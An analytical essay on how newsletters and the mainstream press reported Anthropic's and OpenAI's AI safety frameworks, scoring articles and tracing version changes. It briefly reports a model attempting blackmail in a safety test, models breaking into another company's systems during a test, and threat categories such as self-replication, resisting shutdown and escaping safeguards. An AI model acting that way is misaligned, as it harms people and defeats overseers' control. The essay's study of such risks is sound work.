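# How specialist newsletters and the mainstream press read AI companies' safety frameworks

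## What a safety framework says and how to tell whether a reporter read it

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company says which abilities in its models would be dangerous and what protections it will have in place if a model has them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and calls it the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more have since joined them. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The frameworks began as voluntary, but since January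 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

Safety frameworks are long and change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone. A company can alter what it has promised by rewriting a footnote, and most people will hear of the change only if a reporter finds and explains it. So it matters how closely reporters read the frameworks, and judging that requires some knowledge of what the frameworks say.

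### Following one threshold through the text

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force from 14 May 2025 until version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection. A model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

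An appendix compares what attackers could do with full access to the model with what they could do using the online resources available in 2023, assuming they have money, up to a year, and no specialist training at the start. The main table refers to helping people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the appendix refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them, which is a lower bar if read strictly. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold and that it keeps a confidential list of the capabilities it is worried about.

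Anthropic tests models in two stages. It first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it examined in full, which means either a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. If so, staff carry out a full assessment. They map the ways an attacker might use the model, test it with its safety training removed, try hard to draw out the dangerous ability, and forecast how much further training would add.

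A news story can easily leave out where the burden of proof lies in this assessment. Anthropic has to show that a model is far enough below the threshold, and if it cannot, it must proceed as though the model had crossed it. The policy therefore requires the same response to "the model can help a novice build a weapon" and "the company could not rule it out", even though these are different findings.

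That consequence is a safeguard called ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which consists of two standards. The Deployment Standard covers misuse by customers and has seven criteria, including layered defences, testing by people who play the attacker, and quick fixes for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model to get past its restrictions. The Security Standard covers theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and is meant to stop criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and, since an amendment in version 2.2, sophisticated insiders. The CBRN-3 threshold requires both standards. A different threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, requires only the Security Standard, plus a written argument that the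 model is not pursuing goals of its own in a dangerous way.

The first page of the policy restates a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, but the working rule on page 11 is narrower. If the safeguards are not ready, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance. If no such measure will do, Anthropic withdraws the model and substitutes a weaker one or, where the gap is in security, deletes the weights. It also promises to pause training of any model at least as capable, but only until the Security Standard is met. A footnote says that training may continue even if the Deployment Standard is not met. The statement "Anthropic will pause if its safeguards aren't ready" was therefore true for the Security Standard but not for the Deployment Standard,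 which a reporter could not have learned from the first page alone.

The same two officials decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. Before going ahead, they share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults, but the policy does not require either to approve it at that point. Amending the policy is harder. The two officials propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text, with a log of the differences, before it takes effect. Footnote 17 allows for lower safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

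Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, words the threshold almost as the earlier version did, though it drops radiological and nuclear weapons and adds that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophe. Beside the threshold, it now has one column for Anthropic's own plan and another for industry-wide recommendations, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Someone who compared only the thresholds would think little had changed.

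### How far other companies' frameworks share these parts

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks published by December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Protections on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
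| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out full capability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| A procedure for updates | 12 | none |

The counts show that an element is present but not how firm it is, and the clauses METR quotes vary a good deal. Microsoft writes that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment". The Google DeepMind passage under the same heading lists circumstances in which a model counts as acceptable, including that the company has "otherwise" judged its security adequate. OpenAI leaves the final decision to its chief executive or someone the chief executive names, "including accepting any residual risks". xAI is unusual in giving numbers. Before release, its model must answer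 fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A reporter who writes that a company, "like its rivals", has promised to stop if things get dangerous may be right by METR's table and still mislead readers.

### Three kinds of outlet

Specialist newsletters are publications mainly about AI or AI policy, such as Transformer, Obsolete and Don't Worry About the Vase. One person or a small staff writes them for readers who already know what a threshold is, and their posts can run to many thousands of words. The Obsolete article *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, for instance, is by a freelance journalist who is also writing a book about the race to build superintelligence. That article appeared around the release of the model it discusses, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, sometimes waits. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,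 Mowshowitz (2026) put off discussing Anthropic's stock-market filing until the next day so that he could "actually Do the Reading".

Technology desks are the full-time technology reporters at larger outlets such as Time, Fortune, TechCrunch and Wired. They write for people interested in business or technology, usually at ordinary article length and often within hours or days. Anthropic released a 120-page system card, which is a report published with a model that describes its tests and safeguards. Fortune (2025) covered it the following week, opening with the model's attempt at blackmail during a safety test and then asking whether frightening headlines would discourage other companies from being as open.

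General news outlets are newspapers, broadcasters and agencies whose AI stories have to make sense to people with no special interest in AI. The stories are mostly short and quickly produced, and they spread to other outlets. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reported it for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and a San Diego television station had the story on its website the same day.

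The line between specialist and general news is not strict. A full-time technology reporter may write the CNN story that a local station republishes, and that story counts as general news because of who ends up reading it.

### Six checks, and one article scored

To compare coverage of one framework with coverage of another, it helps to ask the same questions of every article:

1. Does it name a capability threshold? "Dangerous capabilities" is too vague to count.
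2. Does it name the safeguard tied to that threshold?
3. Does it report what changed from the last version?
4. Does it say who decides, and who can amend the text?
5. Does it quote the operative words, meaning those that create or limit a duty, such as "will", "may" and "unless"?
6. Does it compare the company's conduct with the text?

Each answer is yes, partly or no. A reporter can often meet the first two criteria from a company's announcement alone. The third usually requires comparing two documents, the fourth and fifth require reading the body of the policy, and the sixth requires some reporting. An article can do all six things and still get one of them wrong, so errors need to be noted separately.

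One example is a short CNBC story about version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, which came out on 31 March 2025. NBC Miami's website carried the story as *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

The story passes the first check because it describes the new threshold, a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical and biological weapons, and mentions two more thresholds about automating AI research. However, it softens the policy's wording from "substantially uplift" to "potentially help".

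It fails on the safeguard because "new security protections" is too vague. The policy specified ASL-4, a standard Anthropic had not yet written. In version 2.2, which the company says amended only a footnote, Anthropic still promises the details "in a future update". Arguably, the news was that Anthropic had added a threshold without settling how it would respond when a model reached it.

The story partly passes the third check. It reports the thresholds as updates, but at first it also presented security measures from the previous October as new, and CNBC had to correct that. It does not mention that in the same revision Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The omission is understandable, because Anthropic (2026), the company's web page of policy updates, describes the replacement commitment without mentioning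 the old one, which appears only in the policy's changelog. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* discussed the ASL-4 promise two months later and also needed a clarification. It now says that the web page did not highlight the change but linked to a marked-up PDF that discussed it.

The story omits who decides and who can amend the framework, so the answer to the fourth check is no. The answer to the fifth is partly, because the quoted phrase identifies whose weapons programme is at issue but not how much help would count.

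CNBC's short item does better on the sixth than one might expect. CNBC noted that Anthropic had planned an executive risk council and an in-house security team, and got the company to confirm that both now existed. The rating is "partly" because the only evidence is the company's word.

The story's score of one yes, three partlies and two noes is respectable for a few hundred words that also covered OpenAI's latest funding round. The corrected version still has two errors. It describes the council, the security team and a plan to sweep offices for hidden devices as part of the policy, but Anthropic published them in a separate note and called them "non-binding". Its opening question is also wrong, because it is about which "model safety levels are powerful enough" to need more protection. Since October 2024 the levels have referred to sets of safeguards rather than to models, so "powerful"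 cannot describe a level.

### What the scores can bear, and what others have measured

The cases that follow were chosen because something in each framework was new or in dispute. They can show whether a detail reached a wide readership or got lost on the way, but not what share of all coverage gets frameworks right. They also lean towards Anthropic, which has published and revised a lot of text but attracted relatively few headlines. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a count of 12,000 articles from 2025 by the media-monitoring firm Carma, gave Anthropic 4% of company-level AI coverage and OpenAI 22%. One reader did the scoring with no second coder to check it, and another reader might well change some of the "partly" scores. Where an article is behind a paywall, a sentence in the visible text can be enough for a "yes", but the score is never "no" just because a detail doesn't appear there.

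Searches found no published content analysis of how the press covers safety frameworks, so there is no established scale to borrow. Researchers have studied the frameworks themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria to establish what they commit each company to do. Others have studied AI news, but to answer different questions. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared which AI risks the press emphasised in six countries, and found that left- and right-leaning American outlets had different priorities and used politicised language. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) is a similar study of 27 countries, and notes that earlier research had mostly mapped topics and sentiment.

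Studies of AI coverage still usually measure sentiment. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) coded 498 articles about AI in Danish companies and found 47% positive and 21% negative. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American stories drew cautionary morals more often than those elsewhere, but that the gap was much smaller after accounting for the region's gloomier news in general. Neither result shows whether a reporter described a document correctly.

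Studies of sourcing are more relevant. Reuters Institute's 2018 study *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of AI reporting in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement, and a third of the sources came from industry, according to the institute's later article *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found that the tone was generally cautious but more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. A new safety framework also reaches newsrooms as a company's announcement about itself, and in the first hours the company may be the only party that has read the text.

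## The first frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI, 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. It is unclear what general news outlets or technology desks published about Anthropic's policy in its first week, so the press coverage discussed below is all about OpenAI's document. Specialists wrote about both, and some disputed whether Anthropic had really promised to stop.

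### Anthropic's promise to pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic defined the safety levels it thought it would need soon and left the higher ones for later. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet add much to what a search engine offers. A model could reach ASL-3 in two ways, only the second of which had a numerical threshold. Access to the model might "substantially increase" the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, compared with what people could do using search engines and textbooks. Or the model might show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at 50% of a list of test tasks.

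The policy implicitly required Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the procedures for their level. Read literally, the "and/or" would let the company keep training a model as long as it held back the release. Two pages later, the policy partly limited that option with a firmer commitment to pause training before a model's abilities outstripped the company's "Containment Measures", which mainly protect the weights from theft.

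Under its policy, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It designed the tests to go off early, aiming for a sixfold safety buffer. If a test went off, training could continue if the containment measures were ready. Otherwise, Anthropic would pause and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights and decide whether to delete them.

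Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The rules for amending the policy were much the same as in version 2.2. The company could "envisage a substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

In its announcement that day, Anthropic wrote that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic put the point more strongly that November in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government for the AI Safety Summit, calling the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

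### The argument over what Anthropic had promised

Critics on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety post, thought the promise was weaker than it sounded. One complaint in 2023 was that training had to stop only if the security measures were missing, and Anthropic could put those in place whenever it chose. Once a model's weights were secure, no test result would make it too dangerous to train. Mowshowitz, whose post on the policy came out after the summit, more than six weeks after the release, similarly thought that the limits on releasing models looked firm but the limits on training them didn't.

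A fuller version of the argument appeared on the forum after Google DeepMind had published its own framework, at least eight months after Anthropic's release. It was mainly about how Anthropic had presented its policy. The critic allowed that Anthropic's statements might be literally true, but said people had taken them to mean that the company would stop until it could make more powerful models safe, when it could also end the pause by revising the policy to require less. Anthropic had not yet written any safeguards for ASL-4, the level at which this critic thought AI might start to threaten human survival, so nobody could assume they would be good enough. The protections for ASL-3 were loosely worded, and no independent body would check whether they had reduced the risk.

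The text supports most of this criticism, though the critics perhaps gave too little weight to the procedure. Once a test was triggered without the containment measures in place, Anthropic had to pause. To resume, it had to build the measures or amend the policy publicly with the board's approval, which is a real constraint. Anthropic also said openly that the policy was provisional, calling its commitments "our current best guess". Still, a promise to pause is weaker if the company can rewrite the policy, and Anthropic did remove the commitment that way in February 2026.

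### OpenAI's rule for releasing and developing models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and spread by itself. OpenAI would score each risk as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them (the "post-mitigation" score). Only models with "a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below" could be deployed, and only those with a post-mitigation score of high or below could be "developed further".

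For CBRN weapons, the levels worked like this:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI may do if the model is still at this level with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give about as much help as textbooks and search engines | Release it |
| Medium | Give existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | Release it |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or give someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, enough help to create a threat | Develop it further but not release it |
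| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, give anyone enough help to create a known one, or carry out the whole process when connected to equipment | Neither, apart from work that makes it safer |

The rule used a model's "post-mitigation" score, so a model that scored high without safeguards could still go on sale if safeguards brought the score down to medium. OpenAI noted that limiting access to trusted customers might count as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) restated the rule in February, two months before the company rewrote the framework.

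A Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate would make the decisions by default. The board would receive the reports and could reverse a decision or order a different course.

### What the first week's news picked out

Five of seven news stories from the first week put the OpenAI board's power over safety decisions in the headline or first sentence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) is time-stamped 18:03 UTC on the day of release. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran a Reuters story the next day, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). CNN's story that week was Thorbecke's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. Two technology sites, Gizmodo and SiliconANGLE, mentioned the board's power in their opening sentences. Axios mentioned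 it further down, and the Washington Post's story left it out, at least in the version another paper reprinted.

OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November, and he had returned five days later. Even readers who knew nothing else about OpenAI's governance knew this, and Bloomberg connected it to the company's framework in the first few lines of its report.

Most of the five described the board's power fairly, but the headlines made it sound more like a required sign-off than it was. OpenAI could release a model without the board's approval, and the directors would have to step in to stop it. They could also release a model that the executives wanted to hold back, which the headlines did not suggest.

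Two of the stories misstated the powers set out in OpenAI's framework. Gizmodo told readers that the directors could overrule Altman on "any decisions he makes", but the framework deals only with decisions made under it. SiliconANGLE's headline, *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023), gives the veto to the wrong body, though the story's first sentence correctly gives it to the board. OpenAI wrote that its leadership could decide without the advisory group, which did not have the ability to "filibuster", and it gave no veto to the team that tests the models either. SiliconANGLE was quoting OpenAI's announcement, which might explain the mistake, but Gizmodo quoted a sentence from the framework's governance pages and still overstated what they allowed.

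*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, also began with the hierarchy and the board at the top of it, so general reporters weren't the only ones interested in who outranked whom. The article did explain that the chief executive could override the advisory group.

Axios' story and a reprint of the Washington Post's are available in full, and neither names a capability threshold. Headlines alone are not enough to tell whether other stories named one.

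Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), published on the day of release, came closest. It gave the four risk levels, the limits on release and development, and the board's right to overrule the chief executive in three bullet points. It did not explain what a model would have to be able to do to score high or critical. It also left "post-mitigation" out of the release rule, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI would never release a model whose underlying abilities were high-risk, even though the previous bullet mentions that OpenAI would score models before and after adding safeguards. Axios gets a "partly" on the first of the six checks.

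IBJ, an Indianapolis business paper, reprinted the Washington Post's story as *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*. Slashdot, a technology news site, credits the same opening text to the Post. The reprint mentions neither the risk levels nor the board's power to overrule, though IBJ may have cut the original. Most of it is about Aleksander Madry, the head of OpenAI's preparedness team, and the people he wanted to hire. The Post came close to describing a threshold when it wrote that the team would watch for help with weapons "beyond what people can find online through regular research", which is roughly the baseline for OpenAI's lowest level. The reprint doesn't specify how much help beyond that baseline would make OpenAI hold a model back.

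The Post's interview produced information that most rewrites of an announcement would lack, including that OpenAI had begun discussions with the US agency that oversees nuclear technology. But the kinds of danger it listed were not very new. Madry had already set out the framework's four risk categories in a statement to the US Senate while OpenAI was still drafting the framework. The scoring levels and their consequences were newer.

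### What the specialists found

Not all close readings by specialists took weeks. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained the scoring system, and its writer hoped that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the finished version. The writer also called it a good day for AI safety, which suggests that the post went up on release day. For a day or so, a forum reader may have known more about the framework than someone who followed the story in several newspapers.

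Mowshowitz went through the framework one threshold at a time in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post whose exact date is uncertain. Several thresholds seemed too high to Mowshowitz, and some of the steps between them seemed too small. OpenAI rated a model as high risk if it could help someone with basic biology training make a weapon, and as critical if it could help anyone make one. Mowshowitz pointed out that a great many people could get through the relevant parts of an introductory course anyway with GPT-4 and a digital textbook.

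The sharpest objection, from Mowshowitz, was to the development rule, which would let OpenAI keep working on a model with "critical" abilities if safeguards brought its score down to "high". He argued that the dangerous model already exists by then, and nobody knows whether it is safe to keep training it. He thought the company should stop earlier, when more training might plausibly produce such a model. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by also applying the rule to models the company forecasts will reach "critical", but it requires only that safeguards be ready in time.

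Mowshowitz also examined the board's power more closely than the news stories had, asking whether the directors would really be kept informed and would feel able to use the override. The structure treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt the same way, but Mowshowitz wanted the testing team, the advisory group, the executives and the board each to be able to veto risky steps.

Mowshowitz read the framework closely, but his summary of the cybersecurity levels dropped the same qualification about safeguards that Axios had dropped. He labelled high "can't deploy" and critical "can't develop further". Unlike Axios, he quoted the full rule later in the post and argued with it.

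The Federation of American Scientists, a US science-policy organisation, compared the two frameworks in *Scaling AI Safely*. The Federation wrote it for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that had asked for public comments. It cites research OpenAI published around the end of January 2024, so it came at least six weeks after OpenAI's framework and four months after Anthropic's.

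The Federation assessed the frameworks on nine criteria, including the range of risks covered, the precision of the thresholds, the strength of the safeguards, and how much the company would publish. It judged both "net-positive" but underspecified and not cautious enough. Neither company had stated how much risk it was willing to accept. Anthropic's tests for misuse were much vaguer than its impressively detailed tests for autonomy. OpenAI had made no commitment to publish its scorecards. The Federation also shared Mowshowitz's worry about the development rule. As an example, it noted that OpenAI classed as critical a model's ability to copy itself out of the company's systems under current security, and a model that can do that can also escape the other safeguards.

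Close readers disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. The Federation viewed Anthropic's commitment to pause more favorably than the critics on LessWrong did, and quoted it as one of the "costly signals" that the companies were serious. But it worried that the emergency clause might let Anthropic loosen its rules by pointing to another developer that Anthropic considered reckless.

### How much to expect of a first-day story

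The reporters have a decent defence, because the frameworks' existence was news. No law required either company to publish one, and only two leading developers had written one of this kind by the end of 2023. Mowshowitz found plenty wrong with OpenAI's, but the first takeaway he listed was being "very happy the preparedness framework exists at all".

Both documents were also unfinished. OpenAI described its own risk levels as "speculative", and its sample scorecard had "X%" where the test results would go. Anthropic was still preparing its ASL-3 safeguards. Neither company had announced that a model had reached a level that would block its release, so the exact wording had not yet had practical consequences. A reporter who spent half an article defining "high" would have been explaining something that OpenAI expected to change. Even the Federation, with weeks to work on it, complained that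 reasonable people would disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant.

It was also reasonable to lead with the board. Who can overrule whom is one of the most important parts of a framework, and the specialists discussed it too.

Novelty is a weaker excuse for how the press covered the release rule. OpenAI stated the rule in one sentence on the second page, and Axios fit most of it into a bullet point. In it, OpenAI said what it would refuse to do, so readers could have held the company to it later. Novelty doesn't excuse SiliconANGLE's headline either, since OpenAI had added the line about the advisory group "for the avoidance of doubt".

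## OpenAI's rewrites of its framework, April 2025 and August 2026

OpenAI called its first framework a beta and replaced it on 15 April 2025, just before releasing its o3 model. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was still in force in August 2026, when the company announced another rewrite. By then OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and OpenAI could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the level at which version 2 calls for a halt to development. Of the four 2025 articles on version 2 that are available in full, only one mentioned the provision for a halt.

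### What version 2 changed

OpenAI now tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. To be tracked, a danger must meet five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI dropped persuasion, one of its four categories in 2023, because it decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It left persuasion to its usage rules, its guidelines on how models should behave, and its investigations of misuse. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of "Research Categories", which have no thresholds. That list also includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist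 shutdown, but not persuasion.

OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no practical part in its decisions, and kept High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is Critical if, given tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

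A High model needs security controls while OpenAI is developing it, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. OpenAI had not yet decided which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, so the table of thresholds includes an instruction to "halt further development" until the company has specified the standard. Elsewhere, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

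The 2023 rule, that OpenAI would release only models scoring medium or below after safeguards, rested on a weak test, although it sounds stricter than this. OpenAI had planned to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on, an approach it calls "flawed" in version 2. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a newsletter post from the day of release, explains that a safeguarded model will usually refuse when a tester asks for something dangerous, but a determined user can still jailbreak it, so a low score is weak evidence that the model is safe.

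Staff now write a Safeguards Report instead of running the second round of tests. It lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm, matches each to a safeguard, gives evidence that the safeguard works, and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and makes a recommendation. This may be the most useful change in version 2, but it would be hard to convey in a headline.

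A less visible change concerns fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow task. Someone who can fine-tune a model may get more dangerous help from it than someone who can only type prompts. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" as well as its base models. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning for tests only as an example of what might be appropriate "if the weights will be released". Otherwise, OpenAI will test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. A footnote adds that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a big jump in ability. The change log describes the new approach to testing without mentioning the old promise.

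Finally, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its requirements for a kind of danger if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that category without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower them only if the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. It must also share information to support that last claim.

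### Which changes the outlets reported

TechCrunch's story, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), put the exception triggered by rivals' releases in its headline and first paragraph. So did *OpenAI says it could ‘adjust’ AI model safeguards* (2025), published three days later, apparently by Euronews. Goldman and Kahn's (2025) Fortune story, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, led with persuasion. The Decoder, which covers only AI, ran a short piece, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Mowshowitz took longer, as he often does, and published *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* on 2 May.

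| Change in version 2 | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| Persuasion dropped | Goldman and Kahn (lead), AI Lab Watch, Mowshowitz |
| Low and Medium removed | Mowshowitz |
| Safeguards required at High and Critical | The Decoder, AI Lab Watch, Mowshowitz; Goldman and Kahn in part |
| Halt at Critical until a standard exists | Mowshowitz |
| Promise to test fine-tuned versions dropped | Goldman and Kahn, citing a former employee; AI Lab Watch quotes the old promise in a footnote |
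| Safeguards Reports | The Decoder |
| Exception if a rival releases a high-risk system | TechCrunch (lead), Euronews (lead), Goldman and Kahn, The Decoder, AI Lab Watch, Mowshowitz |

All six articles reported the exception for rivals, probably because OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gave it its own bullet point. The bullet point includes the quotable sentence "we may adjust our requirements" and lists the conditions in the sentence after it.

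Fortune quoted the first of those sentences but not the second, along with two critics who saw a race to the bottom, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the longtime OpenAI critic Gary Marcus. OpenAI had written that it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Marcus may still be right, since OpenAI would judge whether it had met its own conditions, but Fortune's readers could not weigh that without knowing the conditions existed. The Decoder mentioned one condition, that the overall risk must not rise. The apparent Euronews story mentioned that OpenAI would have to confirm the situation "rigorously", but told readers that if a rival released a threatening model OpenAI "could do the same", which the exception does not allow.

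The closest readers were the least bothered by the exception. AI Lab Watch called the section good because OpenAI would at least have to admit what it was doing, but did not trust the company to stay ahead of its rival. Mowshowitz thought the exception created decent incentives but was easy to abuse, especially if the reckless competitor was well behind. He wanted OpenAI to have to name the other company and say what that company had done. Anthropic's policy has a similar exception in a footnote.

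None of the four articles available in full mentions another passage that lets rivals' behaviour count. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including models from other companies that have crossed a threshold, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. This passage requires no public acknowledgement, and a company that wanted to relax its safeguards because a competitor had might be able to rely on it instead of the exception.

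Persuasion got a better discussion, mostly thanks to Fortune, where Goldman and Kahn interviewed people who disagreed with each other. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, thought dropping persuasion was a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. An anonymous safety researcher thought it was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to measure before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Among the specialists, AI Lab Watch agreed with the change, while Mowshowitz strongly objected. He argued that OpenAI's criteria exclude harms that people can put right later, but people whom a model has persuaded may no longer want to put anything right.

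Fortune wrote in a less careful headline that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". OpenAI had stopped including persuasion among the risks it rates. "Critical" is the name of a level in this framework, and OpenAI had never rated its models Critical for persuasion.

The Fortune article's more serious error concerns the release rule. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI had promised not to release anything above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it took appropriate steps. They left out the "post-mitigation" qualification, as Axios had in 2023. Under both versions of the framework, OpenAI could release a model with High abilities once it judged the safeguards good enough. Mowshowitz called the new wording "a rather large retreat" but concluded a few sentences later that it was "not a functional change", which is closer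 to the text.

Goldman and Kahn also wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. But Version 2 lets OpenAI release a Critical model without waiting for a rival, provided safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra in September 2026, it cited its safeguards, not a competitor.

The Decoder seems to have worked from the announcement. Its article covers the same points in the same order, except persuasion, which it omits. As a result, it covered more than TechCrunch's headline but also made some mistakes. It said that version 2 "introduces" the High and Critical levels, when OpenAI had kept those two and removed the others. It also said that OpenAI would publish its Safeguards Reports with each new model, but those reports go to the advisory group. OpenAI promises the public "information about safeguards"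 for models beyond the High threshold, which it may redact or summarise.

AI Lab Watch pointed out an ambiguity that neither Fortune nor The Decoder mentioned. Version 2 requires protections against a misaligned model, one that pursues harmful aims of its own, before OpenAI uses a model with High cybersecurity capability widely inside the company. The newsletter noted in a footnote that the requirement might apply only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. That condition appears in the description of the risk beside the requirement, but not in the requirement itself. The ambiguity became important in the 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

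### How Steven Adler's objection reached Fortune

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". His complaint was about fine-tuned models. Fortune reported it the day after the release, adding that Adler was glad to see the framework updated and thought it had probably taken a lot of work.

This happened quickly and did not depend on a newsletter. Someone who knew the old text posted about it, and reporters looking for reactions quoted the post. They could not easily have learned of the point any other way that day, because OpenAI's announcement does not mention fine-tuning. Mowshowitz later warned readers that the change log was incomplete and told them not to rely on it, but he did not mention this omission.

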